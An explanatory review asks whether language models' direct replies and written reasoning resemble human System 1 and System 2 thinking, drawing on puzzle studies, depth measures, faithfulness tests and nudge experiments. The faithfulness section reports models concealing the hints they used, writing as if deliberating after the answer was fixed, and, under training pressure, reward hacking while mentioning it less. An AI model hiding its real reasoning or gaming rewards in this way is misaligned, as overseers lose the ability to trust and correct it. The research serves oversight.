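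Shintel and Nusbaum (2004) disputed this, arguing that even perceiving speech takes mental resources and that understanding dialogue may require controlled processing. Another commentary objected that Pickering and Garrod's "implicit common ground" is just shared knowledge, because speakers need not represent that they share it.

The 2022 study cannot settle this dispute. Its workers deliberated because the task required them to read a conversation and write answers to five questions about it. Their replies show what people can write after thinking carefully about a speaker, but not whether a friend on the telephone would go through the same steps.

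### Writing inferences and choosing among them

A test of whether deliberation helps would have to compare a model that writes and considers its inferences with one that doesn't, and keep everything else the same. Finch and Choi (2025), in *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models*, came closer to this, using 100 conversations from the 2022 data. A separate model wrote ten inferences about each conversation, such as the speaker's motives and what might happen next. GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, then replied with no inferences, with all ten at once, or by first choosing the most useful one and writing a reply around it. Human judges compared the replies in pairs.

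| Comparison | Share preferred for overall quality |
|---|---|
| All ten inferences against none | 70.3% to 29.7% |
| One chosen inference against none | 84.3% to 15.7% |
| One chosen inference against all ten | 63.7% to 36.3% |

Finch and Choi used the same version of GPT-3.5 and the same temperature throughout, so differences in decoding do not explain their results, though they might explain those of the earlier study. Choosing one inference made replies more specific and engaging, but made little difference to how natural they sounded. In early trials, choosing more than one led to long, unfocused replies. The advantage of choosing one is especially relevant to the System 2 label, because weighing several possibilities and settling on one is closer to deliberation than reading a question is.

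The prompts that gave GPT-3.5 inferences also included ten sample replies that used them, while the prompts without inferences included no sample replies. The replies could also differ in length. In one conversation, a speaker had thrown a guest named Jan out of the house for bothering the dog. Without inferences, GPT-3.5 replied that dogs need their space and asked whether Jan understood. After choosing an inference, it replied with sympathy, said that a home should be safe for everyone, and asked how the dog was doing. The second reply is about twice as long, and judges who preferred replies of this kind cited detail more often in their explanations. Finch and Choi also tried the method with Llama 2, an open model from Meta that they considered less powerful, and got poor results, which is consistent with the idea that weaker models benefit less.

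Finch and Choi's other comparisons show how much the measured benefit of inferences depends on the prompt used without them. A 2023 study had introduced Doctor, a method in which a trained model writes a short series of inferences for GPT-3.5 to use, and had found its replies more natural and specific than those of GPT-3.5 alone. When Finch and Choi repeated the comparison with their own plain prompt, which asked for a casual, engaging and appropriate reply, judges preferred GPT-3.5 alone by 80.7 to 19.3 percent. Their plain prompt also beat the 2023 study's plain prompt by 61.3 to 38.7 percent. The sample prompt that Zhou and colleagues print for GPT-3 without a question contains only conversations to continue, with no instructions. A simple request for an engaging reply might have produced some of the improvement that they attributed to common ground.

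## Does a direct reply resemble human intuition?

Simply asking GPT-3.5 for an engaging reply improved what it wrote, so we can infer little about the process behind a reply from its quality. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, so they use puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong in a predictable way. If a model that answers directly works like human intuition, it should make the same mistakes that people make.

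### Trick questions for ten models

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, 150 puzzles like those in the cognitive reflection test. Psychologists use that test to see whether people reconsider a tempting answer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a longer draft of the study, includes examples. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting answer for the camera's price is 40 cents, but the correct answer is 20 cents. In another, seven people take seven hours to tailor seven jackets, and the question is how long four people would take to tailor four. The answer is seven hours, not four. In a third, bats double in number every day and fill a cave in 60 days, so they half fill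 it in 59 days, not 30.

Another 50 questions, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?", contained a false assumption. Psychologists call these semantic illusions. When a model answered as though the assumption were true, the researchers reset it and asked a second question to check whether it had the relevant knowledge. If it lacked that knowledge, they did not count the mistake as intuitive.

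The original puzzles and their solutions were probably in the models' training text, so Hagendorff and colleagues used new ones. Assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the doubling puzzles and the semantic illusions, and a program generated the rest. The new puzzles prevented models from recalling an exact answer, but many followed a fixed pattern, and the researchers accept that some models may have seen enough similar puzzles to solve these "from memory".

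The table compares three of the models with 455 people, who each answered four questions.

| | Puzzles: correct | Puzzles: tempting answer | Semantic illusions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3, latest version | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. GPT-1 answered the puzzle about bats with "a lot". Tempting answers made up less than 5 percent of the early models' answers, 21 percent of a medium-sized GPT-3's and 70 to 90 percent of the largest versions'. A model apparently had to understand a puzzle fairly well before it could make the human mistake. The mistake largely disappeared with ChatGPT.

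*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found similar errors in models from other developers. Tempting but wrong answers made up 56 percent of BLOOM's responses and 63 percent of LLaMA's. Hagendorff and Fabi also tested GPT-3 on puzzles with the misleading wording removed. If the potato simply costs $1, for example, the camera does cost 40 cents. GPT-3 then answered every puzzle of this type correctly, and 98 percent of the doubling puzzles once the doubling was removed. It could do the easier calculation and seems to have used it on the harder puzzles too, which Kahneman and Frederick call attribute substitution when people do it.

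### Answers without written steps

Earlier models answered with a phrase or a single sentence, while 97 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's answers and about 85 percent of GPT-4's included some written reasoning. To see how much this helped, Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, and both models stopped writing out their reasoning. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, but GPT-4's fell from 95 to 88 percent, and its share of tempting answers rose from zero to 10 percent. Written reasoning therefore accounted for only a small part of GPT-4's success.

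The researchers also did the reverse with GPT-3, telling it to use algebra, and it wrote out its reasoning every time. Tempting wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 percent, but correct answers rose only from 5 to 28 percent, while other errors rose from 15 to 43 percent.

GPT-3's direct answers improved when the researchers placed solved puzzles of the same type before the new one. Two examples raised its accuracy on puzzles like the one about jackets from 2 to 92 percent. Seven examples raised it from 12 to 92 percent on doubling puzzles, and 30 raised it from zero to 78 percent on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. The gain on the jacket puzzles may not reflect much understanding, because a model can solve them by repeating the number of hours given in the puzzle. Handley and colleagues objected that people can also reach logical answers through such shortcuts. With ten or more examples,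 GPT-3's accuracy on the semantic illusions rose from 18 to over 64 percent. Shortcuts are a harder way to explain this gain because the illusions have no common pattern.

Hagendorff and colleagues could only speculate about why ChatGPT did so much better, since OpenAI had published few details. They doubted that size was the reason, because ChatGPT-3.5 was probably about as large as the latest GPT-3. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT had benefited from additional training with human feedback and exposure to similar puzzles.

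They concluded that the ChatGPT models had "well developed intuitions", like the logical intuitions that De Neys describes in people. But they had also attributed GPT-3's wrong answers to a process like System 1, on the grounds that the models have no internal means of deliberating. By this reasoning, every direct answer is intuitive, whether right or wrong. The puzzles can therefore show whether a model's answers resemble people's, but not whether the process behind them resembles human intuition. GPT-4's answers were mostly unlike people's.

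### Newer models and pretended mistakes

In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave recent models eight reflection puzzles, four from a published test and four from a new one. One well-known puzzle of this kind is to work out how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. A hole has no dirt in it, but the tempting answer is 27 cubic feet.

In this study, unlike the earlier one, each model had to answer as 150 invented people, some described as unreflective. A model playing an unreflective person well should often give the tempting answer. The table shows how often four models gave that answer with their written reasoning, or "thinking", on and off.

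| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.0% |

If direct answers resembled human intuition and reasoning corrected them, tempting answers should have been more common with thinking off. Instead, they almost disappeared in Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. These models had probably used their reasoning to work out what an unreflective person would say. A related result also suggests that the models were imitating mistakes. People's scores on the two tests correlate at only 0.36, but the correlations were between 0.88 and 0.97 in the three models whose scores varied in the study's main runs. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that the models applied a general pattern for a person's stated level of reflection, whereas different people find different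 puzzles tempting.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended thinking, solved every puzzle in every role unless the instructions said that plausible mistakes were correct for the role. With those instructions, it gave tempting answers 10.2 percent of the time. A model with thinking off may still write some steps in the answer itself, so these results do not prove that the models solved the puzzles in a single forward pass.

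Other tests still find some human-like errors. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini showed signs of the availability heuristic when estimating word frequencies. People who use this heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But the models did better than people on a confirmation-bias task of the kind Wason devised, except when ChatGPT took it in Russian.

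*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on studies of real policies, some with counterintuitive results. In one famous case, daycare centers began fining parents who picked up their children late, and more parents then came late. Models were right about this case only 39 percent of the time. Overall, they did no better on heavily cited studies than on obscure ones, so training on a result did not guarantee that a model would use it. Models may therefore have stopped falling for the traps in familiar types of puzzles while still giving tempting wrong answers to other questions.

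### What one forward pass can compute

The case for calling a direct reply intuitive depends more on how the network works than on its test scores. In one forward pass, a standard model can perform a huge number of operations in parallel within a layer, but each layer needs the previous layer's results, and the number of layers is fixed. This limits how many dependent steps the model can perform in sequence, unless it outputs an intermediate result and uses it as input to the next pass.

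*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. Each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the network can add two pairs at once and then combine the results. Adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten. Of the four Google Gemma 3 models measured, the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, has a depth of at most 4,490. The largest, with 27 billion, has a depth of at most 11,662, only 2.6 times as much.

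Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and give an approximate formula for a standard model:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token within the network, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets round the logarithms up. A model with 100 layers, a *d* of 16,384 and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17), or 9,300. Doubling *d* raises this only to 9,700, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 18,600.

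These are single arithmetic operations, and we can't easily convert them into steps of an argument. But they show that writing lets a model run a longer chain of dependent steps, since a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can run the chain through 1,000 forward passes.

Developers have made models much larger without making them much deeper. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) reports that leading models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had in 2020, and that many of these layers contribute little to the result. OpenAI's Astra may be an exception. It reportedly uses "recurrent depth", which passes text through some of the same layers more than once (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this could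 still make it two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models.

A network may also do much less than its depth allows. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could combine two facts without writing anything first. For example, a question might give the birth years of Ann, Ben and Cara, add that Dan was born in the same year as Ben, include similar statements about two other people, and then ask when Dan was born. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat the 33.3 percent accuracy of guessing among the three years. The largest models had a slight advantage, but it mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

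Larger models trained on more text may do better, as the paper acknowledges, and GPT-4's short answers suggest that they do. The price of the camera is

$$\frac{1.40 - 1.00}{2} = 0.20$$

The subtraction gives the tempting answer, 40 cents, and halving that gives the correct answer, 20 cents. A model that immediately answers "20 cents" must either do both steps inside the network or have learned the whole pattern from other puzzles.

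Planning can require much longer chains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a model could not do much planning in one forward pass. They point to a standard planning problem in which each action affects which situations come next. Shallow networks cannot solve large versions of this problem if some widely believed conjectures in computer science are true. Their argument does not rule out short plans, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it.

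The inferences that Zhou and colleagues found missing from chatbots also take only a few steps. In their example about the forgetful patient, a reader needs just one or two to guess that the nurse had noticed he wasn't getting better. A large model should have enough layers for that, so limited depth probably doesn't explain the reply "That is good."

### Working memory and autonomy

Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, compares language models with human intuition. Both are associative, rely on similarity and statistical patterns, learn from repeated experience, and often fail to follow strict rules. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, also matches neural networks with System 1, but cautions that the features that matter most in people may not matter most in machines. Evans and Stanovich, however,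 treat association and the absence of rules as correlates of Type 1 processing. They define it by two other features, which are harder to apply to a direct reply.

The first is that Type 1 processing does not use working memory. A model can attend to the whole conversation in every forward pass, but that text is not working memory, just as a transcript on a person's desk is not. Hagendorff and colleagues compare the text available to a model to a notepad. A notepad extends working memory only when someone writes intermediate results on it, and in a direct reply the model writes only the reply. After producing "That's", the model can read that word in the next pass, but the word contains no conclusion about the speaker.

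The network also stores what each layer computes for a token, and higher layers can use it when the model processes later tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these results cannot return to earlier layers unless the model writes them out as tokens. A model that replies directly can therefore build on earlier results, but it cannot keep sending them back through the same layers, which would be like a person going over the price of the bat and ball again.

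Adding 500 tokens of background text to the birth-year test weakened two-step inference. The added text resembles the memory tasks that psychologists use to hinder deliberation, but it may simply have made the relevant sentences harder to find, so the result is not good evidence that the network has a working memory.

The second defining feature is autonomy. A model runs only when a program calls it, which is compatible with autonomy because autonomous processes in people also need a trigger. Once a forward pass starts, it runs through the layers without any decision to continue. The same is true of every forward pass that produces a page of written reasoning. If autonomy means only this, it cannot distinguish direct replies from reasoned ones.

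Human autonomous processes also run regardless of a person's goals. In the Stroop task, people who want to name the ink color still read the word. Direct answers from a model are easier to redirect. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions, the share of semantic illusions it answered correctly rose from 18 to 54 percent.

Cognitive decoupling, the other part of Evans and Stanovich's definition, may better distinguish direct from reasoned replies. To play someone who falls for a trick question, a model has to keep that person's answer separate from the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rarely did this without written reasoning. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its thinking at the lowest setting, gave tempting answers 21.3 percent of the time, so a model may not need much written reasoning to play this role.

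### Shared processes or copied mistakes

Models and people may make similar mistakes because they process information in similar ways. Sun argues that if a system shows intuitive behavior across a broad enough range of tasks, it probably has intuition. Sun answers the objection that a model only predicts the next word by distinguishing the task it trains on from the abilities it acquires. People also predict upcoming words when they listen, so people and models may have developed similar solutions. GPT-3's errors support this view to some extent, because the model made them on new puzzles too, but stopped when researchers removed the words that mislead people.

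Alternatively, models may imitate what people write. Hagendorff and Fabi note that people seldom answer a question by challenging it, so the training text has few examples of that response. A model asked about whales' gills may therefore answer as if whales had gills. Hagendorff and Fabi consider imitation only a partial explanation, since the models also made intuitive errors on puzzles they had not seen before.

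A model can evidently reproduce the human preference for deliberation over intuition without using either itself. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, researchers had ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate decisions that people had made by deliberation or by intuition. Like human participants, both models rated deliberation higher. Their average ratings differed from people's by only 0.62 and 0.44 points on an 11-point scale, a similarity the researchers attributed to the training text.

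If models and people shared a process, they should also make the same kinds of mistakes. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most of the tested models' wrong answers did not match known human biases. GPT-3.5 showed such biases most often, but only in 21.7 percent of its answers. Hagendorff and colleagues found a similar pattern in ChatGPT-3.5, which gave the tempting answer to 15 percent of the puzzles and some other wrong answer to 26 percent. GPT-3 was the exception, giving the tempting answer to 80 percent, perhaps partly because every puzzle had one obvious trap.

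Both explanations can be true, because processing a question somewhat as people do may be the best way to predict human mistakes. We cannot tell from answers alone how far models do this. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend also studying the activity inside the networks. Psychologists can detect a conflict between two answers when a person responds slowly or hesitantly, but a standard model uses the same number of layers for each token whether or not the question contains a trap.

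The same question applies to generic replies. A person may say "That's nice" because nothing better comes to mind, but Li and colleagues' explanation of a chatbot's stock phrases doesn't require anything in the network to resemble human intuition.

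## Does written reasoning resemble human deliberation?

A reasoning model writes its reasoning with the same network that produces its answer. If *x* is the question, *r* the reasoning and *a* the answer, the probability of a particular combination is

$$P(r, a \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \; \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t})$$

The first product covers the reasoning tokens, and the second covers the answer tokens. A model that replies directly has only the second product, without *r*, so the difference between the two replies depends on what *r* adds.

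To multiply 47 by 36, a model might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692. Once "1,410" is in the text, every later forward pass takes it in at the first layer, as if it were part of the question. The model can then use all its layers again on this result, so it can do more dependent steps than one pass allows. The text also stores the number until the model needs it for the addition.

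Writing a result down also loses information. Suppose the network gives "1,410" a probability of 90 percent and "1,310" a probability of 10 percent, and sampling picks the second. The text now contains 1,310, with no sign that another number was more probable, and the total will be 1,592 unless the model checks its work.

### Working memory, supposition and comparison

Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing partly by its need for working memory, and a reasoning model's text seems to serve a similar purpose. But human working memory holds only a few items, and people quickly lose them when distracted. The text doesn't fade and can run to many thousands of tokens, which makes it more like notes on paper. A person doing long division on paper still needs working memory to keep track of the current step.

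Psychologists interfere with working memory by giving people dot patterns to remember, and researchers can interfere more directly with a model's written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answers changed. The effect varied substantially between tasks. The text was working somewhat like working memory when damaging it changed the answer, but the model may not have needed the text when the answer stayed the same.

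The second part of the definition is cognitive decoupling. In the bat-and-ball problem, a model can write "Suppose the ball costs 10 cents" and then reject the supposition, as a person checking the answer does. However, the supposition and the facts are in the same text, so the model must have learned to treat a line after "suppose" as provisional. Written reasoning may help with decoupling, since Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro played unreflective people much better when their reasoning was turned on.

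Decoupling also supports hypothetical thinking, the comparison of imagined possibilities. The nearest equivalent in computing may be Monte Carlo tree search, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From System 1 to System 2*, count among the methods that led to reasoning models. A search program repeatedly picks a partial solution, extends it, plays it out to see how well it ends, and records the reward. It picks the partial solution with the highest value of

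$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the total reward from option *i* so far, *n*ᵢ is how often the program has tried it, and *N* is how often it has tried the preceding step. The constant *c* controls how strongly the program favors options it has rarely tried. Suppose one option has earned a total reward of 6 in ten tries, another has earned 2 in four tries, and *c* is 1. Their values are 1.11 and 1.31, so the program tries the second option next, although its average reward is lower. The search program compares these imagined outcomes, and the network only supplies the steps.

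Reasoning models can also explore alternatives within a single text. Li and colleagues' survey reports that OpenAI's o1 and o3 use phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" when they check a step or try another approach. The developers of another model, Marco-o1, inserted such a phrase themselves while building long examples of reasoning. It read "Wait! Maybe I made some mistakes! I need to rethink from scratch". In Stanovich's terms, the reflective mind starts deliberation, and here the developers took over part of that role.

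### Deliberation as a series of intuitive steps

The survey by Li and colleagues describes the history of language models as a move from System 1 to System 2. It places GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the System 1 side because they answer quickly, without step-by-step analysis. It places o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on the System 2 side because they work through a problem in stages, check their own work, and reach expert level in mathematics and programming.

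The survey describes System 2 as a source of "more accurate and rational decisions", but correct answers only correlate with Type 2 processing. Working in stages is therefore better evidence for this comparison than the expert results.

A commentary on De Neys's article offers a better argument for the comparison. It proposes that intuitive processes also carry out deliberation, by producing and manipulating symbols such as words, numerals and diagrams. Its example is long division. A person who can't divide two large numbers at once writes them down in a set format that breaks the task into small problems. The person solves each one by intuition and writes down the result, and the new figures present the next problem. In most deliberation the symbols are imagined, often as inner speech, but the cycle is the same. On this account, System 2 is a "virtual system" that exists only as a pattern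 in what System 1 does.

If human deliberation consists of repeated intuitive steps, it is very similar to how a reasoning model works. Each forward pass solves a small problem, the program adds the result to the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text. One network could therefore do both intuitive and deliberate thinking, just as one set of intuitive processes would in people. This answers a common objection to the comparison, which is that a model has only one mechanism and runs it the same way for "That's nice" as for a page of algebra.

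The proposal would also explain why human deliberation needs working memory, since people have to hold the imagined symbols in mind, and why people can often report their steps, since they can remember the symbols. But the commentary only sketches the idea and doesn't test it experimentally. The proposal also brings dual-process theory closer to Kruglanski's single process, since both kinds of thinking would rely mostly on the same mechanisms. They would still differ in whether the answer comes at once or through a series of intermediate symbols.

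### A separate module for deliberation

Some engineers have instead tried to give each kind of thinking its own network. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests a design in which a base network predicts text and a second network, the coprocessor, handles deliberation. The coprocessor reads what the base network has computed and sends back messages made of numbers instead of words. The base network then uses these messages to predict the text that follows.

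The important comparison was with a single network that received the same number of extra inputs, also lists of numbers, but learned them during training instead of getting them from a second network. If deliberation benefits from a separate module, the two-network design should have done clearly better. The researchers used two small models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Qwen-3 (600 million). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic problems.

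| Design | GPT-2, mathematics | GPT-2, logic | Qwen-3, mathematics | Qwen-3, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with extra inputs | 26.5 | 97.7 | 38.5 | 99.5 |
| Two networks, only the coprocessor trained | 16.5 | 52.6 | 22.4 | 81.0 |
| Two networks, trained together | 31.5 | 99.0 | 38.6 | 99.5 |

Two networks trained together scored 5 points higher in mathematics with GPT-2 and almost no higher with Qwen-3, although they had about twice as many parameters to train. Another method, Coconut, which feeds a single network's last internal result back in as its next input, scored 34.1 percent in mathematics with GPT-2. The two-network design had one large advantage, with Qwen-3 on five general tests after further training on web text, where it averaged 49.4 percent against 40.7 percent. With GPT-2, the averages were 48.5 and 48.1 percent. Coda-Forno and colleagues also report that a single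 network with as many parameters as the pair did better.

The coprocessor's messages were largely redundant, which helps to explain why it added so little. If they had represented different steps of an argument, they should have differed from one another. But after the training on web text, an average of 98.7 percent of the variation in one message lay in the main directions in which another message varied. The researchers then penalized this overlap while training the system on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 55 + 36 − 7 − 19 = 65. With 16 messages, accuracy rose from 51.1 to 62.6 percent, but the same penalty made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

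Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that current versions of a separate module mostly add computation, not that such a module is a bad idea. Their models were also tiny by current standards. Still, the results give no reason to think that a model needs a second network to deliberate, which fits the idea of a virtual system.

### Whether the text shows what decided the answer

A person's stated reasons are not always the real ones. In Wason and Evans's 1975 experiment, people chose the cards the rule named and then wrote logical-sounding justifications. Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reveals what influenced the answer, and they usually test this by giving the model hints.

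In a typical test, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then gets the same question with a hint toward a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning says so:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning credits the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

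In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. When further training taught a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

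Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 35,900 attempts. The models' faithfulness ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training than on size. It also depended on the kind of hint, as models acknowledged appeals to consistency only 35.5 percent of the time and invitations to agree with the user 53.9 percent.

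In a separate keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts contained acknowledgments, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. A user who reads only the answer therefore misses much of what a model writes while reasoning.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for C, and those arguments might then decide the answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning, and a keyword count would treat this as an acknowledgment.

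*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of "Reasoning Theater" in which measurements of a model's internal activity showed that it had settled on an answer early but kept writing as if it were still working the answer out. Training can also make a model's written reasoning match its behavior less closely. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, terms related to reward hacking (earning a reward through a shortcut) became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking rose by 26 percent and the share of hacks the model never mentioned grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

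People also give reasons that did not influence their decisions, so unfaithful reasoning does not set models apart from people. Written reasoning can reasonably be compared to deliberation when the answer depends on it, as when a model multiplies large numbers step by step. If the answer was fixed before the model wrote the text, the text is closer to the justifications that Wason and Evans collected. The same model may produce either kind of text, depending on the question.

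### Using the theory to predict how nudges work

A comparison with psychology is more useful if it makes new predictions. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used dual-process theory to predict how reasoning would affect a model's response to nudges. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that influences people's choices without removing any options or changing the price. Psychologists count a preselected option as a Type 1 nudge, because people can accept it without thinking, and information about other people's choices or opinions as a Type 2 nudge, because people have to weigh it. Reasoning should therefore weaken the first nudge and strengthen the second.

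The researchers adapted an experiment on human shoppers for AI agents, which are programs that operate a web browser on a user's behalf. The agents had to buy groceries for a meal with friends from a simulated online store with six categories, such as milk and pasta, and two products in each. Some agents saw no nudge. Others found one product in each category already selected, or saw one product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The nudge favored one set of products for half the agents and the other set for the rest, so if it had no effect, agents should have picked the favored product half the time.

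Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran 3,600 agents, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high. The agents made 21,600 choices in total. To check that the setting made a difference, the team first asked the models to count letters in words. Accuracy rose from 80.3 percent with reasoning off to 99.3 percent with it on. Most of the gain came from invented words that the models couldn't have memorized.

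*Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that reports a similar experiment on three decision models, which generate no text and simply give a probability to each available option. At each step, the model received the text of the page, its own past actions and the elements it could click, and the program carried out the most probable action. Each model completed 600 shopping trips. The table shows how often each kind of agent chose the favored product.

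| Agent | No nudge | Product preselected | Satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, reasoning off | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Language models, high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 47–49% | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 47–49% | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 47–49% | 99.4% | 96% |

Both predictions about reasoning came true, but the changes were small. Halimeh and colleagues report that reasoning increased susceptibility to the satisfaction label by about 70 percent, but this figure refers to odds, the probability of choosing the product divided by the probability of not choosing it. The probability itself rose by only about 2 percentage points. It was already close to 100 percent, where a small increase in probability can raise the odds steeply.

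The averages also hide large differences between models. Reasoning lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84 to 48 percent, about the rate expected by chance. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's response to the label from 91 to 99 percent, but had no such effect on the larger GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time even without reasoning, so reasoning could not increase its response. The researchers had not predicted these differences and treat them as tentative.

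Other results fit the theory badly. If a Type 2 nudge works only when someone reflects on it, agents with reasoning off should have responded weakly to the label. But they followed it 96 percent of the time, more often than they accepted a preselected product. Even the decision models, which write nothing, followed it 75 to 96 percent of the time. Following the label evidently doesn't require written reasoning, and choosing the product that customers like best may be sensible anyway, particularly for a shopper with little other information.

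Kaltenpoth and colleagues point out that decision models responded more strongly to preselection than to the label, while language models with high reasoning did the opposite. They take the decision models' response as a System 1 pattern. But language models with reasoning off also responded more strongly to the label, so a lack of written reasoning cannot by itself explain the difference. The two experiments used slightly different instructions and software, and the team has not yet compared decision models and language models under identical conditions. Preselection may also have a simpler effect on a decision model, since the next click can take it straight to another category.

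In the human experiment, both nudges worked, but a liking for effortful thought changed their effects only weakly and inconsistently. The language models therefore supported the theory's prediction more clearly than the human shoppers did. This comparison is loose, because switching on a model's reasoning is an intervention, while a liking for thought is a personality trait. Halimeh and colleagues describe their parallel with human thinking as "functional rather than mechanistic". They compare inputs and outputs, and don't claim that the models have either of the two systems.

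### The labels change sides

Researchers disagree about whether a language model that writes text without reasoning first is an example of System 1. Zhou and colleagues (2022) treated it as the standard example. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text one token at a time. Roitman reserves System 1 for models that go directly from an input to a decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one forward pass or a few. Developers of these decision models also call them "System One models".

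GPT-3's reply "That is good" to the caller with the forgetful patient therefore counts as System 1 in the 2022 paper and System 2 in the 2026 guide. Neither is wrong about how the model works. Zhou and colleagues asked whether the model makes an inference before it replies, while Roitman considers how much work it takes to produce text.

The guide's main example shows why cost matters. To estimate how likely a language model thinks it is that an email is spam, someone could ask it many times and count how often it says yes. In the worst case, an estimate within a margin of error ε, with 95 percent confidence, takes

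$$N \geq \frac{0.96}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts. For a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 385. A decision model gives a probability in a single pass. This is a good reason to use one for sorting email, but it has little to do with deliberation, since a language model can produce a thoughtless reply one token at a time. A language model whose whole answer is "yes" may also need only one pass. Roitman presents the labels as an analogy for sorting models by how they compute, and says that they do not imply that a network thinks as people do.

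Other researchers distinguish the two systems differently. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) associates System 2 with explicit, symbolic knowledge, and holds that language models lack an architecture for it, though newer models have become better at logic anyway. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies the labels to tasks. It classes recalling the formula for the area of a circle as System 1, even though it is mathematics, and classes a task as System 2 if models fail at it through reasoning errors despite having the necessary knowledge.

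| Source | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Replying directly to a conversation | A deliberate, logical step that chatbots lack |
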